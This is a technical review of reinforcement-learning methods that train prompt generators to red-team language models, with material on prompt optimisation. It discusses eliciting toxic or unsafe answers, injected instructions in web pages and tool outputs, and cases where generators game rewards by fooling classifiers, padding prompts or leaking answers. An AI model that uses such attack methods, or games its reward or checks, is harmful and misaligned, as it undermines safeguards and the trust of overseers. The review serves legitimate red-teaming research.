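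A designer can also combine an entropy bonus with a KL penalty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) did this in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* to move the generator away from a reference model that was poor at red teaming. If the bonus has weight λ, the optimum is proportional to exp([R(z) + β log π_ref(z)]/(β + λ)). The garbled prompt from before still needs a reward that is higher by 40β to overtake the fluent one. But dividing by β + λ instead of β makes the probabilities of different prompts more even, which raises the combined probability of the huge number of garbled strings. In their test, adding only the entropy bonus slightly improved the share of toxic replies and the embedding distance between prompts, and had no effect on Self-BLEU.

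### Perplexity rewards, token limits and gibberish classifiers

A perplexity reward uses only the reference-model term of the KL penalty. For prompts of a fixed length, it amounts to adding β log π_ref(z) to the reward. This term doesn't depend on how often the generator writes a prompt, so the optimum is still a single prompt. The same is true of a limit on the allowed tokens and of a fixed deduction for text that a classifier labels as gibberish.

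| Tool | Change to the reward of prompt z | What the optimum looks like |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Adds β log π_ref(z) − β log π(z) | Many prompts, weighted by reward and by how natural they are |
| Entropy bonus | Adds −β log π(z) | Many prompts, weighted by reward alone |
| Perplexity reward | Adds β log π_ref(z) | One prompt with a high reward and predictable wording |
| Token limit | None, but some prompts are impossible | The best prompt within the limit |
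| Gibberish classifier | Subtracts a penalty for suspected gibberish | The best prompt after the penalty |

The last three tools suit task prompting, where one good prompt is enough, because their optimum can be a single prompt. In red teaming, they can keep the prompts readable, but keeping them varied requires a separate method.

A token limit can also make prompts look more fluent than they are. Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 both to choose the 20 allowed tokens and to measure the perplexity of the finished prompts, so the drop to 82.1 is partly a direct result of the limit. A prompt such as "I love my life (" is made of likely words, but it isn't a complete sentence or an instruction.

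Gibberish classifiers score the text as a whole. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty based on such a classifier as part of Hong and colleagues' objective, but the objective in Hong and colleagues' main text includes only the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the novelty rewards. If the classifier was active, the KL penalty was not the only reason those prompts were fluent.

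Zhao and colleagues turned the penalty into a constraint. They set a maximum for the average gibberish score, and training raises the penalty's weight while the average is above the maximum and lowers it once the average is below. This way, they don't have to guess a fixed weight in advance, and training doesn't sacrifice other rewards to improve prompts that are already clear enough. But a constraint on the average still allows individual prompts to be gibberish. If the maximum is 0.10, nine prompts that score 0.01 and one that scores 0.90 satisfy it, because their average is 0.099.

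The classifier can also be wrong, and training pushes the generator towards any text that keeps the reward and passes the classifier's test, including nonsense that it fails to recognise. In a similar way, Casper and colleagues' generators learned to produce abusive text that their truth classifiers mislabelled. A KL penalty has a similar weakness if the reference model assigns high probability to bad text.

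### What happens when β varies

Hong and colleagues tested whether a better choice of β could solve the problem by training generators with values above and below their usual one. The generator and the target were both GPT-2 with 137 million weights. The generator added a few words to the beginning of a film review, the target continued the text, and a classifier scored the continuation for toxicity.

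Raising β made the prompts more varied but produced fewer toxic continuations. No value of β matched a generator with novelty rewards on both measures. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also increased variety, but left it far below what the novelty rewards achieved.

They explain that a strong penalty makes the generator imitate the reference model, and ordinary GPT-2 isn't good at provoking toxic text. The formula is consistent with this, and it also shows how much the penalty's effect on success depends on the reference model. If the reward is 1 for a successful prompt and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds 0.1% of the time, β has to be about 0.14 for the optimal generator to succeed half the time. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, β can be about 0.46. A reference model that already succeeds more often, such as one fine-tuned on successful questions,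 therefore allows a stronger penalty for the same success rate.

This calculation also suggests that success and variety need not conflict. If the reward is 0 or 1, the reference model succeeds 0.1% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal generator succeeds 96% of the time, and its successful prompts keep the same proportions as the reference model's. The conflict appears when the reward also varies among successes, as a toxicity score does when it gives one reply 0.96 and another 0.83. A small β then amplifies these differences, which may come more from the classifier than from the prompts. Giving all scores above a threshold the same reward would remove this cause of repetition, but not sampling noise or any imbalance in the reference model.

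Tuning β didn't work in Hong and colleagues' sweep, but that was one test on a small model, and it judged each generator by all the prompts it wrote during training, including the early ones. Tuning could still work in other settings. Sinha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They say the KL term only opposes the pressure towards collapse, so it needs careful tuning. Korbak and colleagues expect the penalty to preserve both fluency and diversity, but acknowledge that their Bayesian account offers little guidance on choosing settings like β.

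Stopping training early is an alternative that takes less compute. A generator that starts as a copy of the reference model can't move far from it in a few steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen level. It cites evidence that, at the same divergence, a penalty produces a higher training score than early stopping but no improvement in what the score is supposed to measure. That evidence comes from training chatbots on human preferences, and a prompt generator may behave differently, especially if it needs a long run to find any prompts that work.

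### When low perplexity means repetition

Any of these remedies can seem to work if perplexity is the only measure of fluency. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained ELF, a model that generates 1,024 tokens at once by turning random noise into text in four steps. They trained it to write about either politics or science, and the reward was a classifier's probability that the text was about the given topic. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large, and they also measured unigram entropy, which is high when a text uses many different tokens and zero when it repeats a single one.

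The results for science were as follows.

| Method | Topic score | Perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF before training | 0.13 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| Flow-GRPO, which changes ELF's weights | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| FAV-B, which changes ELF's weights | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| NPO, which changes only the input noise | 0.94 | 47.5 | 5.14 |

Flow-GRPO and FAV-B ruined the text, although judged by perplexity alone it became far more fluent. The published samples from the end of training include one made entirely of full stops and others that are almost all blank space. GPT-2 gives such text a low perplexity because, after a long row of full stops, the next token is very probably another one. The problem is visible in the unigram entropy. An entropy of 5.11 corresponds to about 166 equally common tokens, and 0.33 to fewer than two.

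Flow-GRPO is a policy gradient method whose objective can include a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. FAV-B instead estimates how the reward changes under small random changes to the output, so the failure occurred with two different kinds of update. NPO left ELF's weights unchanged and trained a second model to choose its input noise. This kept the text close to normal and produced the highest topic score.

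A perplexity reward is riskier here than a KL penalty, as a rough calculation shows. Under GPT-2, 1,024 tokens have a negative log-likelihood of about 3,830 nats at a perplexity of 42.2, and about 940 nats at the repetitive text's perplexity of 2.5. A perplexity reward would therefore favour the repetitive text by nearly 2,900 nats. A KL penalty with GPT-2 as the reference model would favour ordinary text, because sampling it from the reference model has a divergence of zero, while always writing the same repetitive text has a divergence of about 940 nats.

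Yet the Flow-GRPO run for science did have a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Flow-GRPO applies it to the continuous steps inside ELF rather than to tokens, so we can't use the calculation above to judge how strong it was. Shin and colleagues chose each method's settings by how steadily the topic score rose, not by the quality of the text, and a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse but lowered the score.

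ELF writes long texts rather than prompts, and a five-token prompt has less room for this kind of repetition. Longer red-teaming prompts are more prone to it. Unigram entropy would detect a prompt that repeats one word, but not a generator that writes the same well-formed question every time. Detecting that requires comparing prompts with each other, using a measure such as Self-BLEU or embedding distance.

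## Do diversity rewards keep prompts both varied and readable?

A KL penalty compares each prompt with ordinary text, but not with the generator's other prompts. A diversity reward compares each prompt with those other prompts, so a good question can score lower if the generator has already produced many like it. This reward does not keep prompts readable, because nonsense differs from earlier prompts at least as much as a good new question does.

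### Rewarding prompts for being new

Hong and colleagues took their idea from curiosity-driven exploration, a family of methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Besides the film-review experiment, they tested models trained to follow instructions. There the GPT-2 generator received a numbered list of three instructions, drawn at random from a dataset, and wrote the fourth. The target answered it, a classifier scored the answer for toxicity, and PPO trained the generator on the total

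R(z) − β log[π(z)/π_ref(z)] − λ log π(z) + B₁(z) + B₂(z).

R(z) is the toxicity score, from 0 to 1. The next two terms are the KL penalty, with β = 0.001, and the entropy bonus, with λ = 0.01. B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards. B₁ is minus the Self-BLEU overlap between the prompt and all the prompts the generator has written since training began. B₂ is minus the average cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the embeddings of those earlier prompts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Both have a weight of 1, so copying earlier prompts can lower the reward about as much as a highly toxic answer can raise it.

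The novelty penalty depends on past prompts, whereas an entropy bonus depends only on the generator's current probabilities. Suppose prompt A earns a reward of 0.9 and prompt B earns 0.8, and each prompt's penalty is the share of past prompts that are copies of it. The generator first settles on A. By the time A makes up 80% of past prompts, its net reward is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, while B's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the generator switches to B. The net rewards are equal when A makes up 55% of past prompts, and the mix should settle near that split.

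However, the best policy under the novelty rewards is still to write only whichever prompt currently earns the most reward. The rewards therefore vary the prompts written over the course of training, but not necessarily those the generator writes at any one point. Hong and colleagues evaluated all the prompts written during training, so a generator that moved from theme to theme would do well on their test even if the finished model wrote about only one theme.

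Hong and colleagues ran each method three times with different random seeds. On film reviews, the novelty rewards produced much more varied prompts than ordinary training, with about the same share of toxic continuations. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, the novelty rewards increased both variety and the share of toxic continuations. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps more with these models because prompts that work are harder to find.

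The ablations support the idea that memory matters, since extra randomness from either the entropy bonus or a higher temperature helped much less than the novelty rewards did. Adding the Self-BLEU reward improved variety in both wording and meaning, and combining both novelty rewards with the entropy bonus gave the most. Raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 1.0 made the prompts considerably less effective.

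### Varied answers from the same question

Another way to encourage variety is to reward differences between the target's answers. Hong and colleagues included this as a baseline, and it produced less varied prompts than the novelty rewards did. In their samples for Dolly, the generator trained this way kept writing nearly the same vulgar question but got different answers.

A generator rewarded for varied answers can keep repeating one prompt, because a language model usually samples its answers. If one prompt draws four unrelated answers, they earn a high diversity score, and the reward gives the generator no incentive to change the prompt. Such a reward may still be useful to someone who wants to know the range of bad things a model can write, but it doesn't measure how many different prompts lead to them.

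Hong and colleagues present this baseline as Casper and colleagues' method, but Casper and colleagues compared the target model's embeddings of the prompts in a batch. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original method's diversity term.

### Nonsense is also new

Two random strings of tokens share almost no word sequences, so a generator can earn a high Self-BLEU reward by producing noise. The advantage of noise may grow during training, because after 100,000 prompts, many of the short word sequences in an ordinary question have already appeared in earlier prompts, while most of those in a random string have not.

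The KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. In the earlier comparison, a garbled five-token prompt was 40 nats less likely than a fluent one. At β = 0.001, that difference lowers the reward by only 0.04, and a garbled prompt could easily gain more than that from novelty. The entropy bonus weakens the penalty further. With β = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the optimal policy would produce the garbled prompt only about 38 times less often than a fluent prompt with the same reward, and there are vastly more garbled strings than fluent ones.

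So something else kept the prompts readable. In the instruction-following experiments, it was probably the gibberish classifier that Zhao and colleagues mention. Hong and colleagues confirm in their appendix that they subtracted the classifier's estimated probability of gibberish from the reward, and all the methods easily learned to satisfy the classifier. They describe no such penalty for film reviews. Those prompts may have stayed readable mainly because the generator started as a pretrained model and was trained for a limited time.

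The classifier rules out gibberish but not all incomplete sentences. Hong and colleagues noticed that the novelty-trained generator sometimes wrote them, because Dolly tends to continue an unfinished sentence instead of treating it as an instruction.

### Harmless questions with high toxicity scores

Hong and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic answers. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses. Their main table gives four examples, none of which contains anything most readers would call toxic.

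The classifier rated some of Llama's replies as more likely toxic than not, although they were polite and only wrong or silly. When asked "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?", Llama thanked the user and explained that a language model can't become a doctor. The classifier gave this answer a 94% probability of being toxic. It gave 88% to a reply that a question about the life of a Chinese cook made no sense, 85% to a reply that a child can't do anything for a parent, and 51% to a reply that college football is not a real activity.

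The system prompt, the instructions given to Llama before each question, probably contributed. It told the model to explain itself whenever a question was incoherent, and all four answers do so. The generator may have learned to write slightly confused questions because they draw denials, some of which the classifier mislabels as insults. Hong and colleagues used a classifier trained on statements about groups of people, and a sentence about what a Chinese cook or a child cannot do somewhat resembles those statements.

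The four examples don't show how many of the 196 were false alarms. But if this run produced 40,000 prompts, like the other instruction-following runs, 196 is only 0.5% of them, and a classifier could easily make that many mistakes. For comparison, sixteen participants wrote 100 prompts in total, and none drew an answer that scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the automatic method's strength, but at a rate of 0.5%, 100 of its prompts would also produce no high scores about 61% of the time.

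The questions in the table differ from one another, and most are in ordinary English. A generator can therefore score well on the novelty rewards, the gibberish classifier and the toxicity classifier at the same time without eliciting any toxic answers.

### Toxic enough, then varied

Zhao and colleagues argue that maximising the toxicity score is part of the problem. Their method, DiveR-CT, instead uses a minimum average toxicity as a constraint. Training adjusts the constraint's weight, λ, which falls once the average is high enough. DiveR-CT also treats the gibberish penalty as a constraint with a weight that training adjusts.

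With λ = 1, a prompt with a toxicity score of 0.96 and a novelty of 0.5 has a total of 1.46, slightly higher than the 1.43 for a prompt with a toxicity score of 0.83 and a novelty of 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.98 and 1.015, so the more novel prompt ranks first.

The second change in DiveR-CT is to compare each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the record. An average over all past prompts changes slowly when the record is long. Suppose ordinary prompts have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.1 to one unusual prompt, which the generator now starts repeating. Under the average, with 9,000 ordinary prompts on record, the generator can write the unusual one 4,000 times before it stops scoring as more novel than the rest. With 90,000 on record, it can do so 40,000 times. Under DiveR-CT, the prompt's novelty is as low as possible after 16 copies, because all its nearest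 neighbours are then identical to it.

Self-BLEU is less vulnerable to exact repetition because a single earlier copy gives complete overlap. But a generator can still lower its Self-BLEU score by rewording the unusual prompt.

Zhao and colleagues compared methods at similar success rates, again with three seeds. In this table, higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity of wording (from Self-BLEU) | Diversity of meaning (from embeddings) |
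|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL penalty | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity, high toxicity weight | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity, medium weight | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Curiosity, low weight | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 |

Most of the gain comes from having a novelty reward at all. DiveR-CT adds a clear improvement in wording at the highest success rate and smaller improvements elsewhere. It is also easier to control because it adjusts its weight during training. The curiosity method's success rate fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues switched to the tougher Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models without changing its weights.

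The success rates are close to the chosen minimums. An answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.5, so if every answer scored exactly 0.7, the success rate would be 100%. A rate of 68.6% suggests that most scores are near 0 or 1 and that roughly three prompts in ten fail. The constraint therefore seems to increase variety mainly by allowing failures, and less by accepting mildly toxic answers.

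One ablation shows that a generator can improve on one diversity measure while getting worse on another. When Zhao and colleagues averaged over the whole record instead of the 16 nearest neighbours, diversity of meaning rose from 0.391 to 0.411, because the reward now targeted that measure directly, but diversity of wording fell from 0.834 to 0.792.

DiveR-CT uses the same kind of gibberish classifier as the curiosity method to keep out nonsense. Using the classifier's score as a constraint instead of a reward had little effect on variety. To test for errors in the toxicity classifier, Zhao and colleagues scored the answers with a second classifier not used in training. Success rates fell most for the generators that had optimized the original toxicity score most aggressively, and DiveR-CT kept more of its successes than the curiosity method. But the second classifier's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection,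 suggests it was built for Danish, so it may classify English poorly.

### A separate goal for every prompt

If the only reward is for toxicity, the generator can keep earning it by repeating one successful prompt. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* by splitting the task in two. A language model first produces thousands of different goals, either from a few examples or by summarising an existing dataset. The generator then writes a prompt for one goal at a time, and another language model judges whether the target model's answer met that goal.

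A generator that always writes the same prompt can succeed on perhaps one of 100 unrelated goals, so varied goals force some variety in the prompts. Beutel and colleagues also reward the first attempt at each goal for staying close to an example written for that goal. The examples rarely work, but they are readable and differ from each other, so nonsense earns less reward.

The resulting prompts still tended to share a format, such as a request for a satirical article, with only the subject changed. Beutel and colleagues therefore let the generator make several attempts at each goal and rewarded each new attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. They measured this difference after removing the part of each embedding that the goals account for. Suppose embeddings had two coordinates, one for subject and one for style. Prompts at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) look very different, with a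 cosine similarity of −0.8. Removing the subject coordinate turns both into (0, 1), which gives them a similarity of 1.

During development, the generator learned to raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its prompts. Beutel and colleagues responded with a length penalty that cuts the reward by up to half. They also multiplied the rewards instead of adding them. Adding would give a completely novel prompt that fails the same total, 1, as a successful copy, whereas multiplying gives both 0 and gives 0.49 to a prompt that scores 0.7 on both novelty and success. Novel nonsense is therefore rewarded only if the judge also scores it as successful.

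Beutel and colleagues used generators about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. One experiment aimed to elicit unsafe answers, and an attack succeeded if the answer scored high on OpenAI's moderation classifier. They tested the trained generators on goals absent from training, with ten attempts at each.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
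| Moderation score only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity method did much worse in Beutel and colleagues' tests than in Hong and colleagues' own, and its success rate varied widely between runs. Beutel and colleagues also wrote that its prompts looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". The results probably differ partly because they tested finished generators, which may write about only one theme at a time, instead of all the prompts written during training. The models and tuning also differed, so the evaluation may not explain the whole gap.

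The separate goals achieved less than the table suggests. Half of the success reward came from meeting the goal and half from the moderation score, and the generators mostly optimized the moderation score. The prompts varied, but the answers met the stated goal only 15% of the time for the single-attempt generator and 3% for the other two.

A second experiment, on instructions hidden in web pages and tool outputs, measured success only by the judge of each goal. The untrained generator succeeded 2% of the time and the trained ones 32% to 42%. Overall diversity was only slightly lower for the trained generators (0.20 or 0.21) than for the untrained one (0.23). Goals seem to preserve most of the variety when the generator can't earn a reward by ignoring them.

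### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Unlike novelty rewards and separate goals, which add to reward maximisation, generative flow networks (GFlowNets) replace it. GFlowNets train the generator to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so that π(z) = R(z)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts.

The table shows the difference for three prompts. The last column raises each reward to the tenth power before dividing the probability among the prompts, which favours the higher-reward prompts more strongly.

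| Prompt | Reward | Maximising the average | In proportion to R | In proportion to R¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 76% |
| B | 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 24% |
| C | 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Average reward | | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Maximisation discards B because its reward is 0.1 lower. Proportional sampling keeps B, which slightly lowers the average reward, and the power controls how much reward is given up for variety.

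Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to prompt generators. They minimise the trajectory balance loss,

(log Z + log π(z) − log R(z))²,

and estimate Z during training. The loss is zero when the prompt has exactly its target probability. In the example, Z is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8. If the generator writes A 80% of the time, the expression in brackets is log(1.8 × 0.8/0.9) = 0.47, and the update makes A less likely, even though it is the best prompt. An ordinary policy gradient would keep making it more likely.

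The loss also works on prompts that the current generator did not produce. Lee and colleagues store earlier prompts and train on them again, so a good prompt can still contribute to training after the generator has almost stopped producing it.

Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The earlier formula for that bonus gives the same target if the reward is log R(z), so proportional sampling has the same weakness. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 garbled strings a score of 0.2 each. Their total is 200, compared with 1.8 for the three real prompts, so the generator should write nonsense more than 99% of the time.

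To prevent this, Lee and colleagues multiply the toxicity reward by the prompt's probability under a reference model, with each factor raised to its own power. These powers are hard to set. In one of their examples, three grammatical prompts have almost the same toxicity score, but the two longer, more specific ones are far less probable under the reference model. By their figures, the generator should write the shortest prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. But giving toxicity more influence leads the generator to write text that fools the classifier.

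Lee and colleagues address this with a second round of training. They collect the prompts that passed a minimum score for both toxicity and probability, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on them, weighting each prompt equally. This round takes less than 5% of the total training time. It makes the result less sensitive to the exact powers, since a prompt only has to pass the two thresholds. They report that their prompts were more varied and effective than those from earlier methods on five target models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

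Zhao and colleagues object that the method depends on about 3,000 human-written prompts as a starting point for the generator. They argue that matching probabilities to rewards gives the generator no incentive to look for kinds of prompt it has never found.

### Training that reaches the target

A generator can also collapse into near-identical prompts even when it is trained to match a varied set of prompts. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Lee and colleagues' method that apparently left out the second round, and its prompts had a Self-BLEU of 0.98 out of 1. The researchers blame errors in estimating Z and noise in the toxicity score.

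Their loss compares two prompts at a time:

(log[π(a)/π(b)] − log[R(a)/R(b)])².

Z cancels, so training doesn't need to estimate it. In the example, A should be 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely as B. If A is eight times as likely, the loss is large, and the update brings the two probabilities closer together.

To reduce the effect of noise, Kwon and colleagues ignore pairs whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.5. The log rewards of A and B differ by only 0.12, so training would skip that pair. It would still compare each with C, and those two comparisons determine the ratio of A to B. Kwon and colleagues prove that the target stays the same as long as the remaining comparisons link all the prompts.

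They also replaced the reference-model factor with a fluency rule. They average the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in a prompt and set the reward to zero if the average falls below a limit. The best limit was around −10, a probability of about one in 22,000, which allows a few rare names. RLPrompt's garbled prompts average about −12.4 per token under GPT-2, so they would probably fail.

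The next table shows how many of 1,024 prompts were both successful and distinct, counting prompts with similar embeddings as one. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters generated the prompts, and the target was its instruction-tuned version.

| Reward | Loss that estimates Z | Loss that compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity alone | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity times reference probability | 14 | 20 |
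| Toxicity, with a minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Toxicity, with the seven-token rule | 67 | 108 |

With toxicity alone as the reward, both versions learned to write gibberish that the classifier scored as slightly toxic, and none of it worked, as expected from the example with 1,000 garbled strings. Changing the fluency rule alone also helped more than changing the loss alone. Replacing the reference factor with the seven-token rule raised the count from 14 to 67 under the old loss, while the new loss alone raised it to 20. Using the batch's mean or median avoids estimating Z, just as comparing pairs does, and gave counts of 106 and 110, about the same as the 108 from pairs. However, comparing pairs also lets training skip the noisy comparisons, which raised the count to 121.

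In the main comparison, averaged over three runs, the full method found 134 distinct prompts with a success rate of 92.6%. PPO found 3, with a success rate of 91.7%, and PPO with curiosity rewards found 4, with a success rate of 36.8%. Like Beutel and colleagues' experiment, this one tested the generators after training.

The ranking depends on the measure, however. Jailbreak-R1, a larger generator that Kwon and colleagues did not retrain for this target, succeeded only 7.4% of the time and found 75 distinct prompts. But its typical prompts were more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 0.07, compared with 0.64 for Stable-GFlowNet, and embeddings that were much further apart. Random strings would also do well on Self-BLEU, and would count as many distinct prompts if the classifier accepted them, so these numbers are of little use without a check on both success and fluency.

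Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require a measure of diversity. They trained copies of the target to refuse the prompts one method had found, then tested those copies on another method's prompts. The copy trained on the original GFlowNet's prompts still gave harmful answers to 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's, while the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts gave harmful answers to 0.03% of the original GFlowNet's. Meaningless variation would be unlikely to produce such a large difference, although the same kind of classifier judged the answers in both directions. When a different classifier, ShieldGemma, was used instead, Stable-GFlowNet's success rate against the original target was almost unchanged, at 93.6%.

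## Do generators built on current models still drift?

Prompts from recent generators still drift, but published examples are rarely nonsense, even where nothing in the reward discourages it. These generators are usually instruction-tuned language models, which can already write a clear instruction. Training with GRPO or PPO starts from those instructions, and the finished prompts are often several paragraphs long instead of five tokens. The prompts can become repetitive, ask for strange things or contain the answer, and in red teaming they can all use the same framing.

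### Why a fluent start makes nonsense rare

A policy gradient learns only from prompts that the generator writes. RLPrompt added a new network to its generator, which may have scrambled the first samples. *p1* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) instead trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that writes ordinary English from the start. At each step, the generator wrote 16 system prompts for the target model, which adds up to 8,000 after 500 steps. A typical garbled prompt from RLPrompt's rewriting task has a probability of about one in 10²⁷ under GPT-2. If the new generator gives such strings a similar probability, it will never write one, so it can't learn that one would score well.

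The target model has changed too. RoBERTa did worse with full instructions than with terse prompts. But developers now train most language models to follow instructions, so describing the task clearly is a good way to raise the score.

Neither change adds a term for grammar to the reward. If one of the 16 prompts has no capital letters and happens to score best, the update makes both its advice and its lower-case style more likely, and no other term counteracts the change in style. Small oddities can build up this way, even though the generator cannot suddenly jump to a random string.

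### Fluency that the reward ignored

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested how well Norwegian chatbots stay fluent when training doesn't reward fluency. They started from a language model that wrote fluent Norwegian and fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations so that it would answer requests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers, eight per request. A judge model, whose own Norwegian was poor, scored the answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not fluency.

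Five native speakers compared the results. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model beat its own judge on fluency in 91.8% of comparisons and a model fine-tuned on machine-translated answers in 67.5%. Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic score from 0 to 100. The judges scored between 39 and 84, while the models they trained all scored between 92 and 94. The correlation between a judge's score and the score of the model it trained was 0.07.

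The starting point affected the final score, which was 91.0 instead of 94.2 when the 1,000 initial conversations were machine translations into Norwegian. Training the model on its own samples had preserved its fluency, but also some of the faults it had picked up beforehand.

These results are encouraging for prompt generators, with two reservations. The training included a KL penalty, so the results don't show that a model's own samples are enough to keep it fluent. The judge also read the answers themselves and would probably have marked down a garbled one, whereas a prompt generator's reward usually comes from what the target model does with the prompt.

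### Readable prompts that ask for odd things

Gao and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor a fluency term. Their reward was the share of the target's answers that were correct. They list RLPrompt and two methods from 2024, PRewrite and StablePrompt, among earlier uses of reinforcement learning to write prompts. They print about a dozen of their learned prompts, all readable, though they didn't measure readability.

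One of their tasks was IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact constraints on wording and format. The prompt they print from before training is a conventional paragraph, and the target model reaches 34.7% accuracy with it. With the prompt from step 500, accuracy is 38.6%. That prompt is still grammatical and makes sense, but it has no capital letters.

The other task was AIME, a mathematics competition. The generator trained on questions from 2024, and the table shows the target's accuracy on the 2025 questions.

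| Training questions | Accuracy | The printed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.0% | n/a |
| All 30 | 47.2% | Conventional advice on solving problems |
| One pair | 50.1% | Demands confused reasoning full of mistakes |
| Another pair | 54.0% | Demands raw, unedited thoughts, and forbids markdown seven times |

The run on all 30 questions is weak evidence that prompts stay conventional, because its training reward never rose. Gao and colleagues explain why. Suppose there are N system prompts, the target answers one question M times under each, and pₙ is the true success rate under prompt n. The expected variance of the measured rewards is

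(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average success rate. The first part is luck in the target's answers, and the second is the real difference between prompts. With 16 prompts, success rates near 50% and a true spread of 5 percentage points, the second part is 0.0025. The first is 0.23 with one answer per prompt, and still 0.007 with 32.

Adding questions reduces the effect of luck, but it can also hide real differences between prompts. If prompt A leads to success 70% of the time on one question and 30% on another, and prompt B does the reverse, their averages are identical even though they differ by 40 points on each question. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for a pair of questions on which the candidate prompts really differed, and trained on that pair alone. The generator learned more from this stronger signal, and its prompts moved further from ordinary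 advice.

The two oddest prompts in the table therefore came from runs in which the generator learned something. Their instructions are clear, but a person would be unlikely to write them. One tells the target to make wrong guesses and calculation errors before answering. The other ends by telling it to wait for a problem, although the problem follows immediately. The generator had been asked for a prompt that would make the target reason like a human, so training probably exaggerated an idea that was there from the start. Both prompts may work by getting the target to explore more before answering, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

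A developer can read these prompts, which is an improvement on "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", but can't tell from the wording why they work. The wording might even mislead, since someone who took the first prompt literally would expect worse results in mathematics.

*p1* used no KL penalty, so it is the best evidence here that a fluent starting model can be enough to keep prompts readable. This evidence is limited because the runs were short and the learning rate was low, at one millionth. A longer run might have drifted further.

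### Prompts that contain the answer

A generator that sees the question can earn a reward by solving it and putting the answer in the prompt. Batorski and Swoboda (2025) ran into this problem in *GPS* because their generator writes a new prompt for every question. Both the generator and the target were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained the generator with GRPO on mathematics, logic and programming, and tested it on other tasks, such as summarising conversations.

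A leaked answer defeats the purpose of the method, which is to teach the generator how to prompt. If the generator supplies the answers itself, replacing the target with a stronger model brings little benefit. The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, is unlikely to prevent leaks, because language models naturally state an answer they have just worked out. The other parts of the reward check the format of the generator's text and of the target's answer, so a leaked answer can pass those too.

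Batorski and Swoboda tried two remedies. In one, a judge model subtracts 1 from the reward if it finds the answer in the prompt. In the other, the training program sometimes tests the prompt on randomly chosen questions from the same task instead of the question it was written for, so including that question's answer doesn't help.

The second remedy works only if the program swaps questions often enough. Suppose a prompt that doesn't leak the answer leads to a correct answer 80% of the time on any question, while one that does leak it succeeds 85% of the time on its own question and 50% of the time on others. If the program swaps questions 10% of the time, the leaking prompt averages 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%, so training still favours it. At 20% it averages 78%, and training favours the other prompt. But more frequent swaps also make the prompts less specific to each question, and that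 specificity was the reason for writing them individually.

The judge version did better at simplifying sentences, scoring 52.1 against 48.1 on SARI, which compares a rewrite with human ones. The version that swapped questions 10% of the time did better at summarising, scoring 40.0 against 38.1 on a measure of word overlap. Both remedies beat the handwritten prompts. Batorski and Swoboda list ablations of the separate prompts and of these remedies, which address leaked answers rather than grammar. The KL penalty and the fluent starting model could each plausibly explain why GPS produces readable prompts, but those ablations don't separate their effects.

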